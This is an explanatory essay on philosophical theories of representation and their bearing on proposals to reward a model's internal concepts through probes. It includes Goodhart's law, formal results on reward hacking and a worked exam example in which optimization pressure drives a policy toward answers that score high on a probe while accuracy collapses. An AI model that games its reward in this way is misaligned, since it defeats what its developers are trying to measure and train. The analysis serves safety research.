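# Theories of content behind proposals to reward a model's internal concepts

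## Rewarding internal states, and three accounts of what such states mean

Developers usually train an AI model by scoring its outputs, such as answers, essays or moves in a game. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would base the score on the model's internal states instead. Researchers look for a state that stands for some concept, such as truth or human flourishing, and train the model to act so that this state takes a high value. Any such proposal depends on the state really standing for that concept, and therefore on some view, stated or not, of what makes a state inside a machine stand for one thing and not another. Philosophers of mind have debated this for about half a century, mostly using brains and frogs as examples. Some think that what a state stands for depends on what it correlates with, others on its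 role in the system, and others on the history that shaped it.

### From activations to a reward

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on the input and feed the next layer. If h(s) denotes the activations that an input s produces at a chosen layer, and the list has d numbers, then h(s) is a point in d-dimensional space. In a large language model, d is in the thousands. A direction in this space is a list w of d weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a single number, w · h(s), which measures how far the network's state lies along that direction.

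Some directions correspond to recognisable subjects. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Researchers found a direction that became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When they amplified the activity along that direction, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

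A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs a few thousand statements through the model, records h(s) for each, labels each statement true or false, and fits the weights w and a constant b so that

g(h(s)) = σ(w · h(s) + b)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.) The researcher then checks the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting. The model itself stays as it was throughout.

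A readout is any number or answer that someone computes from internal states and treats as a report of a concept. Both a probe's output and the plain value of w · h(s) are readouts. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) produces an output and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from a person's rating, an automatic test or a probe. If the policy writes a paragraph s and the reward is the truth probe's score, g(h(s)), training pushes the policy towards whatever raises that score. Other proposals skip this training and have a model that plans ahead search for actions whose predicted results score highly on the readout.

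Rewarding internal states is attractive because reading them can take less work than checking outputs. Anyone can check the sum 17 + 25, but an expert may need an afternoon to check a paragraph of medical claims, and reading a fluent falsehood won't show whether the model that wrote it carried the information that it was false. If the activations carry that information, a probe extracts it with a few thousand multiplications. Chalmers gives a related reason based on safety. People who want to control a system need to know whether it treats a dangerous outcome as something that has happened or as a goal, and they can't learn this from a list of the concepts active inside it.

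However, as Chalmers also points out, training a probe requires examples with known labels, which are easy to get in a board game but hard to get in realistic settings. Researchers therefore fit a probe where labels are easy to get and hope to rely on it where they are scarce. The readout's reference distribution is the set of situations in which they fitted and checked it. Outside that distribution, nobody has compared the readout with the facts, so trusting it depends on believing that the underlying state still means the same thing.

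### A horse state and a cow at night

The content of a state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others, while a belief that today is hot can be true or false on different days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers count a state as a representation only if it can be wrong. They call this kind of error misrepresentation. A state misrepresents when it is active but what it stands for is absent, and this counts as an error rather than a sign that the state has a wider meaning.

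Machine-learning researchers use "representation" more loosely, for any internal encoding of an input. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that usage in engineering. They object that some researchers go from it to strong claims about what models represent without explaining what determines the content of a representation.

In an invented example, a farm has a camera connected to a neural network. The developers trained the network on daylight photographs that the farm's staff had labelled. Activation along one direction in the network, the horse state, rises when a horse stands before the camera, and the later layers respond by entering "horse" in a log and opening the paddock gate. One night a cow wanders up, the horse state rises, and the network logs "horse" and opens the gate. Nearly everyone would call this a mistake. A theory of content has to explain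 what makes it a mistake without assuming from the start that the state means horse.

### The correlational account

On the correlational account, a state's content is whatever the state reliably varies with over some set of situations. The account builds on relations like the one between smoke and fire, where smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it and the two go together. Fred Dretske analyzed this kind of relation, which he called indication, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his later version, a state of type R indicates a condition C when C obtains and the probability of C given R is one, provided that certain background conditions hold. Dretske saw that representation requires more than indication, because a representation can be false, but R can indicate C only if C obtains.

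Jerry Fodor raised the same problem for the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents horses if and only if horses always cause it. Suppose that over a year horses activate the horse state 970 times and cows at night activate it 30 times. Then P(horse | R) is 0.97, but P(horse or cow at night | R) is one. Under this theory, the state therefore means "horse or cow at night", and activating in response to a cow at night was not a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat, but under the theory her belief is the true one that there is a cat or a small fox. Whatever causes an apparent error becomes part of what the state means. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such meanings.

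Lowering the required probability does not help. If 0.95 is enough, "horse" qualifies, but so do "horse or cow at night" and "large animal", because a condition that covers more cases can never be less probable. A theory could also require the state to be active whenever the condition obtains. That rules out "large animal", since many cows pass by day without activating the horse state. But "horse or cow at night" still matches the cases in which the state is active better than "horse" does.

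A more promising repair restricts the situations that count. The state's content is whatever causes it in good conditions, such as daylight, and anything that happens in bad conditions may be error. Fodor called proposals of this kind type 1 theories. Their defender must explain why daylight is a good condition without saying that the state gets horses right in daylight, since that already assumes the state means "horse". Even if daylight is granted as the good condition, nothing in daylight is a cow at night, so "horse" and "horse or cow at night" pick out exactly the same animals there, and a state that correlates with one correlates equally with the other. The daylight photographs are also the network's reference distribution, so a probe that reads the horse state with perfect accuracy on every one of them supports both meanings equally.

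The same difficulty arises for the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Chalmers notes other bridges can also activate. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the direction represents that bridge and sometimes misfires, or represents something broader of which that bridge is the strongest example. It also cannot settle which link in a causal chain a state represents. Landau and Keren observe that a state that responds to dogs also correlates with the pattern of light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, and the causal chain does not determine which of these is the content.

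### The functional-role account

On the functional-role account, the content of a state depends on what produces it, what it combines with and what it causes. Similarly, the sign "+" means addition because of how people use it. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended this view of mental states, usually under the name of conceptual-role semantics. The account is most appealing where correlation is weakest. For example, no sensor detects democracy or the number seven, but a thinker can draw the right inferences about both. The account also suits systems that deal mostly in text. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding cites several researchers who have proposed it as the natural account of meaning in language models.

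On this account, what follows the farm network's horse state matters as well as what comes before it. When the horse state rises, the later layers open the paddock gate, which they would have kept shut if the cow state had risen. Perhaps the horse state also combines with a saddle state to produce the log entry "rider expected". These effects are the same when a cow triggers the horse state. Whether that case counts as an error depends on which parts of the state's role fix its content, and this question is a problem for the account.

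If the state's role covers everything that actually raises it, including cows at night, then its role is to open the gate for horses and night-time cows, and it performs this role without fault. The general reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that philosophers who define causal roles this way pick them from the dispositions a thing really has, so nothing can have the causal role of doing Z while lacking the disposition to do Z. On this view, a gland that cannot secrete its hormone has a different causal role from one that can, and has not failed in its own.

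A defender can reply by giving more weight to the downstream half of the role. Opening the paddock gate and expecting a rider are fitting if a horse is there and foolish if it is a cow. On this version the state means horse, and the error is a mismatch between what triggered the state and what it led to. The reply is reasonable, but "fitting" depends on an outside standard, namely what the gate is for, and that standard may not pick out horses exactly. If the staff would be equally happy to have a donkey in the paddock, the downstream half of the role suits "animal that belongs in the paddock" just as well. Other functionalists, including David Lewis, spoke of a state's normal or characteristic role, which left room for abnormal cases, but they then had to explain what makes a role normal. If it is frequency, then once a state came to fire mostly for cows, firing for a cow would no longer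 be an error. If it is what the state was selected to do, the account takes its notion of error from the historical one.

A functional-role account must also explain how roles inside a system relate to the world outside it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that indefinitely many networks of representations could be internally coherent, so something beyond coherence has to pick out the one that fits our world. Defenders of functional roles have two ways to supply it. A two-factor theory adds a separate account of reference, often causal, to the internal role. A "long-armed" theory extends the role itself beyond the system to things such as horses and gates. Block argued that the long-armed theory amounts to the two-factor one. If he was right, functional role has to be combined with one of the other accounts whenever a concept is about something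 outside the model.

### The historical account

On the historical account, a state's content is what the state was selected or trained to track, whether or not it succeeds now. The account draws on a view of biological function. Most historical theorists hold that a part's function is the past effect that things of its type were selected for, which explains why the part is there now. A pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin when damage stops it from secreting any. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander applied this idea to thoughts.

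Historical accounts of content can easily explain error. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex. Natural selection preserved these neurons because their firing correlated with edges in the visible scene, which gave them the function of detecting edges. A neuron that fires when no edge is present misrepresents, in the same sense that a damaged gland malfunctions. Various historical theorists accept that learning, conditioning and the differential retention of connections in the brain can also confer functions. On that broader view, so can the training of an artificial network.

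On this account, the horse state in the farm example means horse because its function is to track horses. During training, an algorithm strengthened the connections behind the state because their activity in response to pictures of horses brought the network's answers closer to the labels. When the state fires for a cow at night, that is therefore an error, and it would remain one even if the state fired for a cow every night from now on and no horse ever came back to the farm. This verdict is not available on a purely correlational account, and is available on a functional-role account only with further assumptions.

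Yet the verdict is less secure than it looks, because historical theorists disagree about which part of the history determines content. Millikan ties content to the consumer, the part of the system that responds to the state. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that historically kept it in existence. In the standard example, a frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. The snapping mechanism survived because it fed frogs, so on Millikan's account the frog's visual state means that there is frog food about. Papineau starts from desires. A desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, and a belief's content is roughly the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. Neander ties content to the producer, the part that generates the state. Selection can favour a sensitivity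 only if it already exists, and a frog's eye is not sensitive to nutrition, so on her account the frog's state means that something small, dark and moving is there.

These differences affect what the horse state means in the farm case. On Millikan's approach, it means whatever made opening the gate a success in training, most likely that a horse was there. On Neander's, its meaning depends on what the early layers respond to. If the network recognised horses by their outline, the state means something like "horse-shaped outline", and it is not in error when a cow presents that outline in the dark. Harding remarks that theorists of Neander's kind will usually deny that a state misrepresents when the only problem lies in the environment. They still recognise error when the producer malfunctions, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at its own limbs.

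Paul Pietroski challenged Millikan's side of this dispute with a story about the kimu, creatures that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in that state, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red. The climb happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here", even though a kimu may never have met a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Pietroski thought the state obviously means red. Millikan accepted that it means "no snorf here" and argued that what a state represents need not be what causes it. The example makes it hard to maintain that past success determines content regardless of what the creature can detect.

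An artificial network's relevant history is shorter and better documented, but it is not simple. The algorithm on the farm rewarded agreement with the staff's labels, so if the staff had marked every mule as a horse, "what the staff call a horse" would explain the training at least as well as "horse". Language models also go through several stages of training with different objectives, and Harding leaves open which stages give a state its function. The standard version of the account also has the strange consequence that a perfect physical duplicate of a person, created by accident, would have no contentful states.

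### Mixed accounts

Many current theories combine these ingredients. In 1986 Dretske moved to the view that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This view joins correlation to history and is the founding idea of informational teleosemantics ("teleosemantics" is the usual name for theories that base content on functions). Dretske acknowledged a problem with it. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up to their death, but it is unclear whether this involves any misrepresentation, because the function of the bacteria's magnets could be to indicate oxygen-free sediment or only to indicate magnetic north. Neander's theory descends from Dretske's. Nicholas Shea's "varitel semantics" (2018) gives a larger role to what the system does. It holds that a system has representations when it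 produces some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions; when evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival has stabilised that outcome; and when the system produces it through internal parts that stand in useful relations to the environment, which may be correlations or structural similarities. Other hybrids rely less on history, such as Bence Nanay's, which ties a state's function to what would help the organism now. Chalmers classifies most theories by their reliance on information and on use, and reports that appealing to both is increasingly common.

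### Harding's three criteria

These accounts don't give an engineer a way to find out whether a particular state in a particular network represents horses. Harding's paper turns the philosophers' conditions into tests. It divides a network at the layer of interest. The earlier layers turn an input s into activations h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output, which is scored on some task. The activations across the task's inputs represent a property Z if they carry information about Z, the system uses that information to perform the task, and they can misrepresent Z on a given input. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks that theorists of different schools can adapt, not as a new theory of content.

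The test for information is a successful probe, one whose average error on unseen examples falls below some threshold. The reasoning behind it is short. The information that the activations carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the activations. The probe's expected loss, on the standard measure called cross-entropy, can never be smaller than H(Z | h). A low loss therefore guarantees a high value of I. If half the pictures show a horse, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about horses.

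To test whether a system uses information about Z, Harding's "ablate" intervention alters the activations to reduce that information while leaving information about other properties nearly unchanged. Because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The alteration must make every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the later layers less certain about Z, and must hardly change the outputs of probes for other properties. If the system's output then gets worse in the way one would expect, the system was using the information. For example, a language model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. If the model encodes whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two near to 50 per cent each. A shift to "was" at 99 per cent would change the output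 but would not show that the model was using information about number.

The test for misrepresentation instead starts from an input on which the system fails. It applies a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' output towards the true label and again leaves the rest unchanged. If the system's output improves as expected, the activations had misrepresented the input. In Harding's invented example, BERT, an early language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing the activations towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. In the farm example, one would push the activations from the night of the cow towards "not a horse" and see whether the gate stays shut.

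This last test detects an error where correlation found only a wider meaning, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because the experimenter supplies the answer. If the property is "horse", the true label for the night cow is "no", so the correction keeps the gate shut and the output improves. If the property is "horse or cow at night", the true label is "yes", which the activations already match, so there is nothing to correct. The test finds an error under the first description because the experimenter also stipulated that a good output keeps cows out of the paddock. Harding openly stipulates the task and acknowledges that the resulting notion of representation is relative to it. Chalmers accordingly treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition on any adequate theory, and doubts that it helps to determine content.

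### Decodable information and used information

A developer who proposes a truth probe as a reward will know its accuracy on unseen examples, but that figure bears only on the information criterion. A probe is attached from outside the network, so it can decode information that the later layers don't use. The farm network's activations very likely carry the time of day, since daylight affects every pixel. A probe could decode it with high accuracy even if no later layer used it, in which case removing the information would not change the gate or the log.

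A probe can even reach high accuracy through its own computation. Activations preserve nearly everything in the input, so a sufficiently powerful probe can work out from h(s) most of what anyone could work out from the picture. In the first version of the paper, Harding (2023) discusses a safeguard introduced by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, the control task. The experimenter scrambles the labels at random, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them, and rejects any probe design that succeeds. High accuracy from the remaining designs is better evidence that the information is in the activations in an accessible form, but it is not evidence that the model uses that information. Model size adds a further hazard. Landau and Keren cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows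 as models scale.

Evidence of use comes from experiments like one by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2023. They trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could decode from its activations which squares held black pieces and which held white. They then altered the activations so that the probe's output for a given square changed from black to white. The network's next moves fit the altered board better than the real one. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than decoding alone that the network represents the board, because it shows the effect of changing the activations as well as the accuracy of the probe.

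Harding also describes weaknesses in the usual intervention methods. Iterative null space projection trains a linear probe, deletes the part of the activations that the probe reads, and repeats with new probes until none succeeds. A non-linear probe can still recover the property afterwards, so later layers might too, and the deletions can remove information about other properties. Gradient methods adjust the activations until a probe gives the desired answer, but that probe may not read the activations as the later layers do. A third method copies in activations from a second input that differs only in the property under study, which assumes that the network processed the second input correctly. If an intervention has no effect, it may have removed the information in a form that the network never used. If the output changes, the cause may be damage to another property that the experimenter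 did not probe for.

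## What each account predicts when the readout becomes the reward

A probe can pass all of Harding's tests, but only on the model as it was before reward training. Training with the readout as the reward changes the outputs that the probe reads and sometimes the activations behind them. Whether the readout still measures the concept afterwards depends on what made it a measure of that concept, and the three accounts of content differ on this.

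### Three questions to ask of a proposal

Three questions help show which account a proposal relies on. How did the researchers locate the concept inside the model? What did they check before trusting the readout? What must remain true after training for the reward to mean what it did at the start?

Researchers who fit a probe to labelled examples identify the concept by correlation and usually check the probe's accuracy on unseen examples. Others rely on a state's role, which they check by altering the state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Someone who trusts a state because earlier training rewarded the model for tracking the concept relies on history and would have to inspect the labels and objectives used in that training.

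Tests done before training cannot settle whether a readout will still measure the concept once it becomes the reward. On a correlational account, the correlation must hold for the outputs that training will favour. On a role-based account, the layers that produce the state and the layers that respond to it must keep working together as before. On a historical account, later training must keep selecting the state for tracking the concept.

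A single proposal can rely on different accounts at different steps. Suppose a company fits a truth probe to labelled statements, then confirms by intervention that the model uses the probe's direction when it answers questions. Finally, it rewards the probe's output, on the grounds that the model learned about truth in its original training and won't unlearn it. The first step relies on the direction's correlation with truth, the second on its role in the model, and the third on its history. The company has evidence for only the first two. People who make such proposals rarely name a theory of content, so classifying a proposal usually means inferring one from what they did and what they expected to last.

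### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 piece on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A readout used as a reward is a measure that has become a target.

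David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get players who are, on average, worse than their height suggested. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation existed. It is hard to anticipate because it may not appear under weak optimization. Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but the measure doesn't cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Rewarding length in that case produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates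 the measure. The same paper judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this problem reward hacking, in which a policy does well on the reward it receives (the proxy) but badly on the one its designers had in mind (the true reward). In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any readout is therefore hackable, even a very accurate one, so it is more useful to ask how much optimization it can withstand.

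*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition of reward hacking suited to that question. The definition starts from a base policy, an existing pattern of behaviour. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among human drivers, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxies for traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose regulation and chat-model training. In every setting, the correlation held under the base policy but broke down when they optimized the proxy alone, and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

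### An invented example

In an invented example, a model answers exam questions in three styles. Templated answers follow the layout of a textbook solution, plain answers just state a result, and elaborate answers pile up sub-steps and citations. The model gives a correct templated answer with probability 0.300 and a wrong one with probability 0.100. It gives a correct plain answer with probability 0.200 and a wrong one with probability 0.399. Elaborate answers have probability 0.001 and are always wrong. Researchers have found an internal state that they take to represent correctness. Its readout is 0 for plain answers, 1 for templated ones and 2 for elaborate ones.

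We can represent training by multiplying each answer's probability by k to the power of its score, then dividing by the new total so that the probabilities add up to one. The number k measures the optimization pressure, or how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. This rule has a basis in practice, because developers who train chat models commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence. If the penalty has weight β, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is exactly the one this rule gives, with k = e^(1/β), so a lighter penalty means a larger k.

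| k | Average readout | Share of elaborate answers | Correlation of readout with correctness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 1.9% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 199 | 1.33 | 33% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1000 | 1.71 | 71% | −0.82 | 0.21 |

Mild pressure helps because it mostly replaces plain answers, which are correct one time in three, with templated ones, which are correct three times in four. Elaborate answers gain even more from each increase in k, but they start out so rare that they still make up less than 2 per cent of answers at k = 9. Their weight grows with the square of k, while that of templated answers grows only with k, so elaborate answers eventually overtake templated ones. Accuracy peaks at about 0.69 near k = 18, returns to its starting value at k = 199, and then falls towards zero. The average readout rises throughout. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement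 Learning* (2023) uses "Goodharting" only for this pattern, in which optimizing a proxy improves behaviour up to some threshold and then makes it worse. The result is decoupling, in which the readout stays high while the property it was meant to indicate no longer holds.

Ordinary checking could easily miss the danger, because a researcher who compares the readout with the facts on 500 sampled answers has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no elaborate answer. Making the bad answers rarer helps less than one might expect. If they began at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, accuracy would not fall back to 0.50 until k reached about 200,000, but that corresponds to a KL penalty a little under half as heavy as in the one-in-a-thousand case.

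The harm from rewarding the readout also depends on how common its large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows the normal distribution, where large errors are very rare, pursuing the measure does little damage. When large errors are more common, pursuing the measure can drive the goal down without limit, because the highest scores then come mostly from large errors, such as the elaborate answers in the exam example.

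### Frozen and live readers

So far the readout has been a frozen reader, computed on a copy of the model that training cannot alter. It gives a given answer the same score throughout training, so the policy can raise its reward only by producing different answers. A live reader is computed on the model being trained, or on a copy refreshed from it, so the score for a given answer can change during training.

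A short derivation separates the two possibilities. Write π(s) for the probability that the policy produces output s, and g(h(s)) for the readout of the activations on s. The average reward is the sum of π(s) · g(h(s)) over all outputs. By the product rule of calculus, a small change Δ in the model's weights changes the average reward by approximately

Σ g(h(s)) · Δπ(s) + Σ π(s) · Δg(h(s)).

The first sum is the effect of producing different outputs, and the second is the effect of reading the same outputs differently. With a frozen reader, the second sum is zero because the activations come from an unchanging copy. The policy can then exploit the readout only by finding outputs that it scores too highly, such as the elaborate answers. With a live reader, training can also change the representation. If the exam model kept giving the same answers as at k = 1 but its activations shifted until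 every answer scored 2, the average reward would rise from 0.40 to 2 while accuracy stayed at 0.50.

How much the second sum matters depends on the training method. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a number and make outputs with higher reward more likely. The representation then drifts only as a side effect, because the weights that produce the outputs also produce the activations. If developers instead differentiate through the reader, they push the activations directly towards high scores. If they refresh the reader every thousand steps, it behaves like a frozen reader between refreshes and like a live one over the whole run.

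### Correlation under pressure

A correlational theorist would naturally use the readout's reference distribution to determine what the state means. The account predicts success on that distribution but doesn't guarantee it outside, where the correlation may hold, weaken or reverse.

Researchers can estimate how far the guarantee reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the gain in proxy reward, minus a suitable penalty for leaving the base policy, gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. For the exam example, the reasoning is brief. Rescale the readout and correctness so that, under the original policy, each has mean zero and standard deviation one, and let r be the correlation between them. The readout then equals r times correctness plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with correctness. A new policy can raise the average of this error by at most √D, where D is the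 χ² divergence. (To get D, take each output's new probability divided by its old one, subtract one, square the result, and average over the original outputs.) It follows that

gain in correctness ≥ [gain in readout − √((1 − r²) · D)] / r.

At k = 2, D is 0.125 and the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.54; the actual accuracy is 0.57. At k = 9, the guaranteed minimum is 0.48, slightly below the starting accuracy, although the actual accuracy is 0.68. At k = 1000, D is about 509 and the formula guarantees nothing. The KL divergence between the same two policies grows much less, from about 0.5 at k = 9 to 4.6 at k = 1000, because it gives less weight to an output that has become hundreds of times more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence for similar reasons, and in their experiments the penalty let policies improve on the base policy without hacking the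 reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and notes that the penalty keeps a policy closer to its starting point when the proxy is weakly correlated with the true reward.

None of this determines what the state means, and the exam example is a problem for the view that correlation does. Even at the start, the readout's correlation with correctness is only 0.40, while it matches the answer's style perfectly. A strict correlational theorist should conclude that the state always represented style and that the researchers mislabeled it.

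A theorist might instead let the relevant set of situations grow to include whatever the policy now produces. At k = 1000 the state is then a sign that the answer is wrong, so on this reading its content has changed and it doesn't misrepresent anything. It even carries more information about correctness than it did at the start, 0.52 bits rather than 0.13, because a high score has become a good sign of a wrong answer. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a person wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches the wrong way although their internal states carry as much information about the scene as before. A developer needs to fix the reference distribution in advance, or each failure will count as a new meaning under the correlational account.

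### Role under pressure

Suppose that a high value of the state makes the exam model's later layers stop checking and commit to an answer. On the functional-role account, this effect is part of what makes the state mean "correct". If the reader is a frozen copy of the model, the state keeps this effect in the copy however the policy changes. When an elaborate wrong answer raises the state, the copy would commit to it. The state then misfires, provided that its role is to mark answers worth committing to. If its role instead includes everything that raises it, elaborate wrong answers are part of that role and the state does not misfire, which is the same difficulty as with cows at night.

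With a live reader, training can change the state's role. It can raise the state's value on every answer, and the later layers may then stop responding to it because it no longer distinguishes one answer from another. If the model still needs a signal for when to check its work, perhaps because it is also rewarded for correct answers, another state may take over that role. The concept has then moved, and the probe reads a state with little influence on anything. Later training could also restore the role to the original direction or spread it across several. In addition to a falling correlation, the account therefore predicts that altering the state along the probe's direction will stop having its former effects, and that those effects may appear elsewhere.

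Using the readout as a reward also gives the state a new effect, since a high value now strengthens whatever produced it. A narrow view of the state's role excludes this effect because it lies outside the model. A long-armed view includes it, and any high-scoring output then fills that part of the role equally well, whether or not the answer is correct.

### Training as new history

On the historical account, if earlier training preserved the state because it tracked correctness, the state is at first malfunctioning when it activates on an elaborate wrong answer. (A theorist like Neander might deny this if the state was only ever sensitive to style.) If the reader is a frozen copy, training doesn't change it, so its state keeps its old function and continues to malfunction as long as the policy gives it misleading answers.

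For a live reader, further training adds to the selection history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that recent selection determines a part's function. Selection favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function. Similarly, if training preserves a state for long enough because its value is high, and not because it tracks correct answers, the state may lose the function of tracking correctness and may gain a new function or become vestigial. The account doesn't specify how many training steps this takes.

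All this assumes that training counts as selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection but notes that genetic mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. This difference probably doesn't undermine the argument, because in both cases a part's past effects explain why it is there.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies a related standard to behaviour. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. The paper considers the stages of a language model's training, which can include fine-tuning with a reward model. Under this standard, an elaborate wrong answer is a failure when it first appears, but after training has rewarded thousands like it, the next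 one is a success. The standard therefore gives the strongest grounds for calling an outcome an error at the start of training, and weaker grounds as training continues.

### Swampman and copied weights

Role and history usually change together, so it is hard to tell which of them a readout depends on. Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman case, which is awkward for historical accounts, separates them. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, talks and walks like Davidson and would fool his friends. His brain states have the same causes and effects as Davidson's, but they did not come from evolution or learning. On standard historical accounts, his thoughts are therefore about nothing. On a functional-role account based only on present dispositions, they have at least much of the content that Davidson's have.

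A frozen reader gets no training after it is copied, but it has its weights because training produced them in the original model. A historical theorist can therefore say that it inherits the original's functions, much as a new heart inherits the function of pumping blood from earlier hearts. Swampman is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that nobody copied him from Davidson and that he resembles Davidson only by coincidence. His counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights exactly. A model with those weights would give the same readout for every input and respond identically to every intervention, but on the historical account its states would mean nothing.

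Many people take Swampman to refute the historical account, because it seems obvious that he thinks. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replied that this intuition is mistaken. Something could act like a thinker without having the history that thinking requires, just as something could look and taste like water without being H₂O. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, grants that Swampman is a poor example of a representing creature but uses him to make a different argument. He imagines two neuroscience laboratories, one of which receives Davidson and the other Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Their models of memory and navigation would predict and guide medical treatment equally well. Richmond concludes that the success of representational explanations doesn't depend on selection history, though he allows that history is relevant to other questions, such as how an organism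 acquired its capacities.

The argument applies well to a developer who has a model's weights but no record of how they arose, because the weights determine what the model will do on a given input. A record is still useful as evidence, since it shows which inputs shaped the weights and therefore where an untested input is likely to cause trouble. For prediction, then, history matters mainly as a guide to the correlations and roles that nobody has had time to check.

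Swampman would soon start to acquire a history. According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content but thinks he can acquire some by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay written with AI safety in mind, likewise suggests that Swampman's brain would soon start making his thoughts fit the world better. The essay distinguishes things that some process has optimized from things whose present structure merely looks optimized, and holds that the choice between them depends largely on what one wants a theory of meaning to do. If learning can give content to states that had none, it can presumably also change the content of states that had some, which is what the historical account predicts for a live reader.

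### Reliability without semantics

An engineer might object that all this vocabulary describes one event. At k = 1000 the reward is high but accuracy is 0.21, whether we call this a lapsed guarantee, as a correlational theorist does, a misfire, as a role theorist does, or a malfunction, as a historical theorist does. On this view, engineers need to know whether the readout is reliable and can leave its meaning to philosophers. Some philosophers would agree. Frances Egan, for example, holds a form of deflationism about content, which treats talk of content as a gloss that helps people follow a computational explanation, and not as part of the mechanism it explains.

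Much of the objection is right. For a frozen reader, the three accounts make the same predictions about reward and accuracy, and the calculation with r and D doesn't require a theory of meaning. But a readout is reliable only relative to a set of situations, and training on the readout changes that set. To predict whether it will be reliable on outputs that don't exist yet, the engineer needs some view of why it has worked so far. The accounts offer competing explanations, which the engineer can distinguish with certain measurements.

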